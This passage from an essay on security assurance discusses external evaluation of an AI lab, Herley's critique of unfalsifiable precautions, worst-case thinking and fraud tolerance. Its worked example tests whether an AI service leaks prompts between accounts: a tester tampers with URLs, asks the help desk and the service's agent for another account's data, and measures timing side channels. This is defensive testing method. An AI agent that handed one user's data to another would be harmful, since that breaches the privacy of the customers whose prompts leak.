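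Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so the value of the assessment depends on whether the assessors can ask awkward questions and get answers.

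### One claim and four questions

Suppose, for example, a company offers an AI service to the public and states that "users of this AI service cannot learn each other's prompts". To assess this claim, a reviewer can ask what the designers intended, what a user can reach and observe, and which assumptions the claim still depends on.

The designers will probably explain that the service stores each conversation under an account number and shows it only to that account. That specification is reasonable, but the reviewer should check whether the company intends anything that conflicts with it. For example, users may be able to share a conversation through a link that works for anyone who obtains it. The company may also train later models on its customers' prompts, and one of those models might repeat a prompt to a stranger. In either case, other people could see what a user wrote even if an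 engineer correctly said that the storage system was secure.

To find out what a user can reach, a tester opens two accounts and tries to read one account's conversations from the other. She changes the conversation number in the web address, tries the search box, and asks the help desk for the other account's data as if it were her own. If the service includes an agent that can read the company's files, she asks the agent too. The evidence is stronger if every route passes through a single check in the code, because a reviewer can then examine that check instead of trusting the tester to have found every route.

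A user may also be able to observe something that depends on other people's prompts, even if she never reaches them. She sees replies, error messages and usage limits, and she can measure how long each reply takes, which may reveal that the service has recently processed the same text for somebody else. Strict noninterference is too much to ask here, because a busy service is slower for everyone. A realistic requirement is that she may be affected by how much other people send but not by what they write. Let *P* and *P*′ be two sets of other people's prompts with the same lengths and arrival times. Then, for everything she might do (*a*) and all circumstances (*c*),

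$$\text{obs}(a,c,P)=\text{obs}(a,c,P').$$

The reviewer can test this with a guessing game. One person tosses a coin to choose between two prompts of equal length and sends the chosen one from one account. A tester on another account tries to work out which prompt was sent. If nothing leaks, she will be right about half the time. If she is right in 65 of 100 rounds, luck is a poor explanation, because guessing would produce a score that high less than once in 500 attempts. A score near 50 shows only that this tester found no leak with the methods she tried.

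The reviewer should write down anything she has not tested or proved as an assumption, in words that don't take the conclusion for granted. For this service, the assumptions might be that no model trains on customers' prompts, that only a few named employees can read stored conversations, and that the cloud company's computers keep its customers' data separate.

Such a list is worth making even when much of the system has a proof. *The HACMS program*, an account of a US research programme on reliable software, describes how John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. A few were in CompCert, which has a mathematical proof of correctness. Those bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware that the proof assumed was right. In the part that the proof did cover, testing found no case of wrong code in about six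 years of computing time.

After this work, the company might replace its original statement with a longer one: "A user cannot retrieve another organization's stored conversations by any route we tested, and our testers could not tell from replies, errors or timing which of two prompts another organization had sent, provided the three listed assumptions hold." The new statement is less impressive, but a customer can tell what would make it false.

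### When precautions never end

A reviewer could continue with these questions forever, since there is always another channel to measure and another employee who might be dishonest. Nobody ever tells her to stop because, as Herley argues, no observation can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary. Herley traces part of the problem to people treating a precaution as *necessary* when it is only *sufficient* to prevent a particular attack. Several sufficient precautions can be impossible to follow together.

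His example is the advice to use a strong, different password for every account. A different password for each account is enough to stop a theft at one website from affecting the others. But suppose that someone has 100 accounts, each with a random password of 40 bits. She has to remember the passwords and also which account each belongs to, which takes

$$100\times 40+\log_2(100!)\approx 4{,}525\ \text{bits}.$$

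Following the advice from memory is as hard as memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi. Almost nobody can do that, so it can't be necessary for security in any useful sense.

A more modest claim, that a precaution "improves security", has the same problem unless somebody measures outcomes. Even then, failing to find an improvement may prove little. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats have the same experience as passengers on a ship without them until the ship sinks. Some attacks are also too rare to study. If an attack affects one user in a million each year and a precaution halves that rate, an experiment with the usual statistical standards would need about

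$$n\approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{r_1+r_2}{(r_1-r_2)^2}\approx 47\ \text{million}$$

users in each group for a year, where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates.

Without such evidence, experts fall back on judgement. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts, who disagreed greatly over which advice to ordinary users mattered most. A single expert's judgement can also change quickly. Herley's slides *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) describe a proposal to stop websites from hiding passwords behind dots as people type them. Schneier agreed with it on 26 June 2009. A week later, after many angry comments, he wrote, "So was I wrong? Maybe. Okay, probably."

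Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. If those conditions occur and nothing improves, the claim was false. The same rule is useful for defeaters. If a reviewer objects that "a sufficiently motivated attacker" might succeed, the makers can never answer her, because they can't show that any attacker was sufficiently motivated. They can run an experiment to test a more specific objection, such as that someone with two accounts might tell cached prompts from new ones.

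The burden of a precaution matters too. Herley points out that waste is less serious when a precaution takes work once, as with a formal proof, than when it takes work from every user every day. Blinding a calculation against timing attacks puts almost no burden on customers. A rule that makes ten million people change their passwords every month uses a lot of time in total, even if each change takes only a minute.

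### Worst-case thinking and tolerable fraud

Schneier, who did much to popularize the security mindset, has also criticized what he calls worst-case thinking, which is imagining the most terrible outcome and then acting as though it were likely. This ignores probability and usually considers the dangers on only one side of a decision. For example, one person can oppose a nuclear power station because it might melt down, and another can support it because society might collapse without electricity, without either of them comparing the risks. A safety case therefore shouldn't have to prove that every conceivable disaster is impossible. No system could meet that standard, and not building the system has risks too.

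*Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015) shares a passage in which the computer scientist James Mickens makes the same complaint humorously. Mickens says there are only two threat models: your adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or someone else. Nothing will save you from Mossad, but a good password and some care with email will probably be enough against anyone else. Several readers replied that the interesting cases lie in between. Intelligence officers leave to work for criminals, and techniques that were once rare become cheap. A defence that can't stop a government may still force it to choose its targets instead of spying on everyone.

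Businesses that handle payments have found a workable position in that middle ground. They could eliminate nearly all fraud by refusing any slightly suspicious order, but they would also refuse many honest customers. Suppose that a shop sells £100 million of goods a year and loses £200,000 to fraud. A stricter check would stop half the fraud, saving £100,000, but would turn away 2 percent of honest orders. If the shop makes 10 percent profit on its sales, it would lose

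$$0.02\times £100{,}000{,}000\times 0.10=£200{,}000,$$

which is twice what it saves. The shop's managers can know exactly how the thieves operate and still sensibly leave the weakness alone.

This reasoning works because fraud shows up in the accounts. Each loss is small, the total is easy to count, and the shop can tighten its checks if thieves become bolder. The reasoning works much less well for a leak of prompts or medical records, because the owner may never discover the leak and the customers suffer most of the harm. A company that says it tolerates such a risk should be able to explain how it would notice if the losses grew.

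### When design intent is enough

Assurance by design intent is often enough when the stakes are low, people can recover from a failure, and nobody is searching for flaws. A library that prints shelf labels from a computer with no internet connection doesn't need a list of defeaters. If the program misprints a label, the librarian will notice and print another.

Even Yudkowsky's Coral would relax about the trading drones in MIRI's second dialogue if they carried only a limited part of the company's cash each day, the company had enough money to repay every customer for a day's losses, and someone checked paper receipts against the accounts every evening. These conditions would limit how much a trick could cost and how long it could continue, though they wouldn't make the drones harder to trick.

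The conditions don't always occur together. A bridge collapse can kill people irreversibly, yet engineers rely successfully on specifications, calculations and tests, because they understand the loads well and drivers don't search for an arrangement of lorries that would bring the bridge down. But the Nimrod had no enemy looking for its weaknesses either, and its designers' good intentions didn't protect the crew once people had stopped examining the aircraft.

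Recognizing the safe cases takes some suspicion. Coral warns that software that looks harmless can still ruin a company if it corrupts data and nobody notices for a month. A system can also lose its protection without anyone changing a line of code. If the library starts keeping borrowers' records on the label computer and connects it to the internet, the old program has something to steal and strangers can reach it. Assuming that nobody is looking for flaws is also becoming less reliable, now that a model can cheaply search an entire operating system for them.
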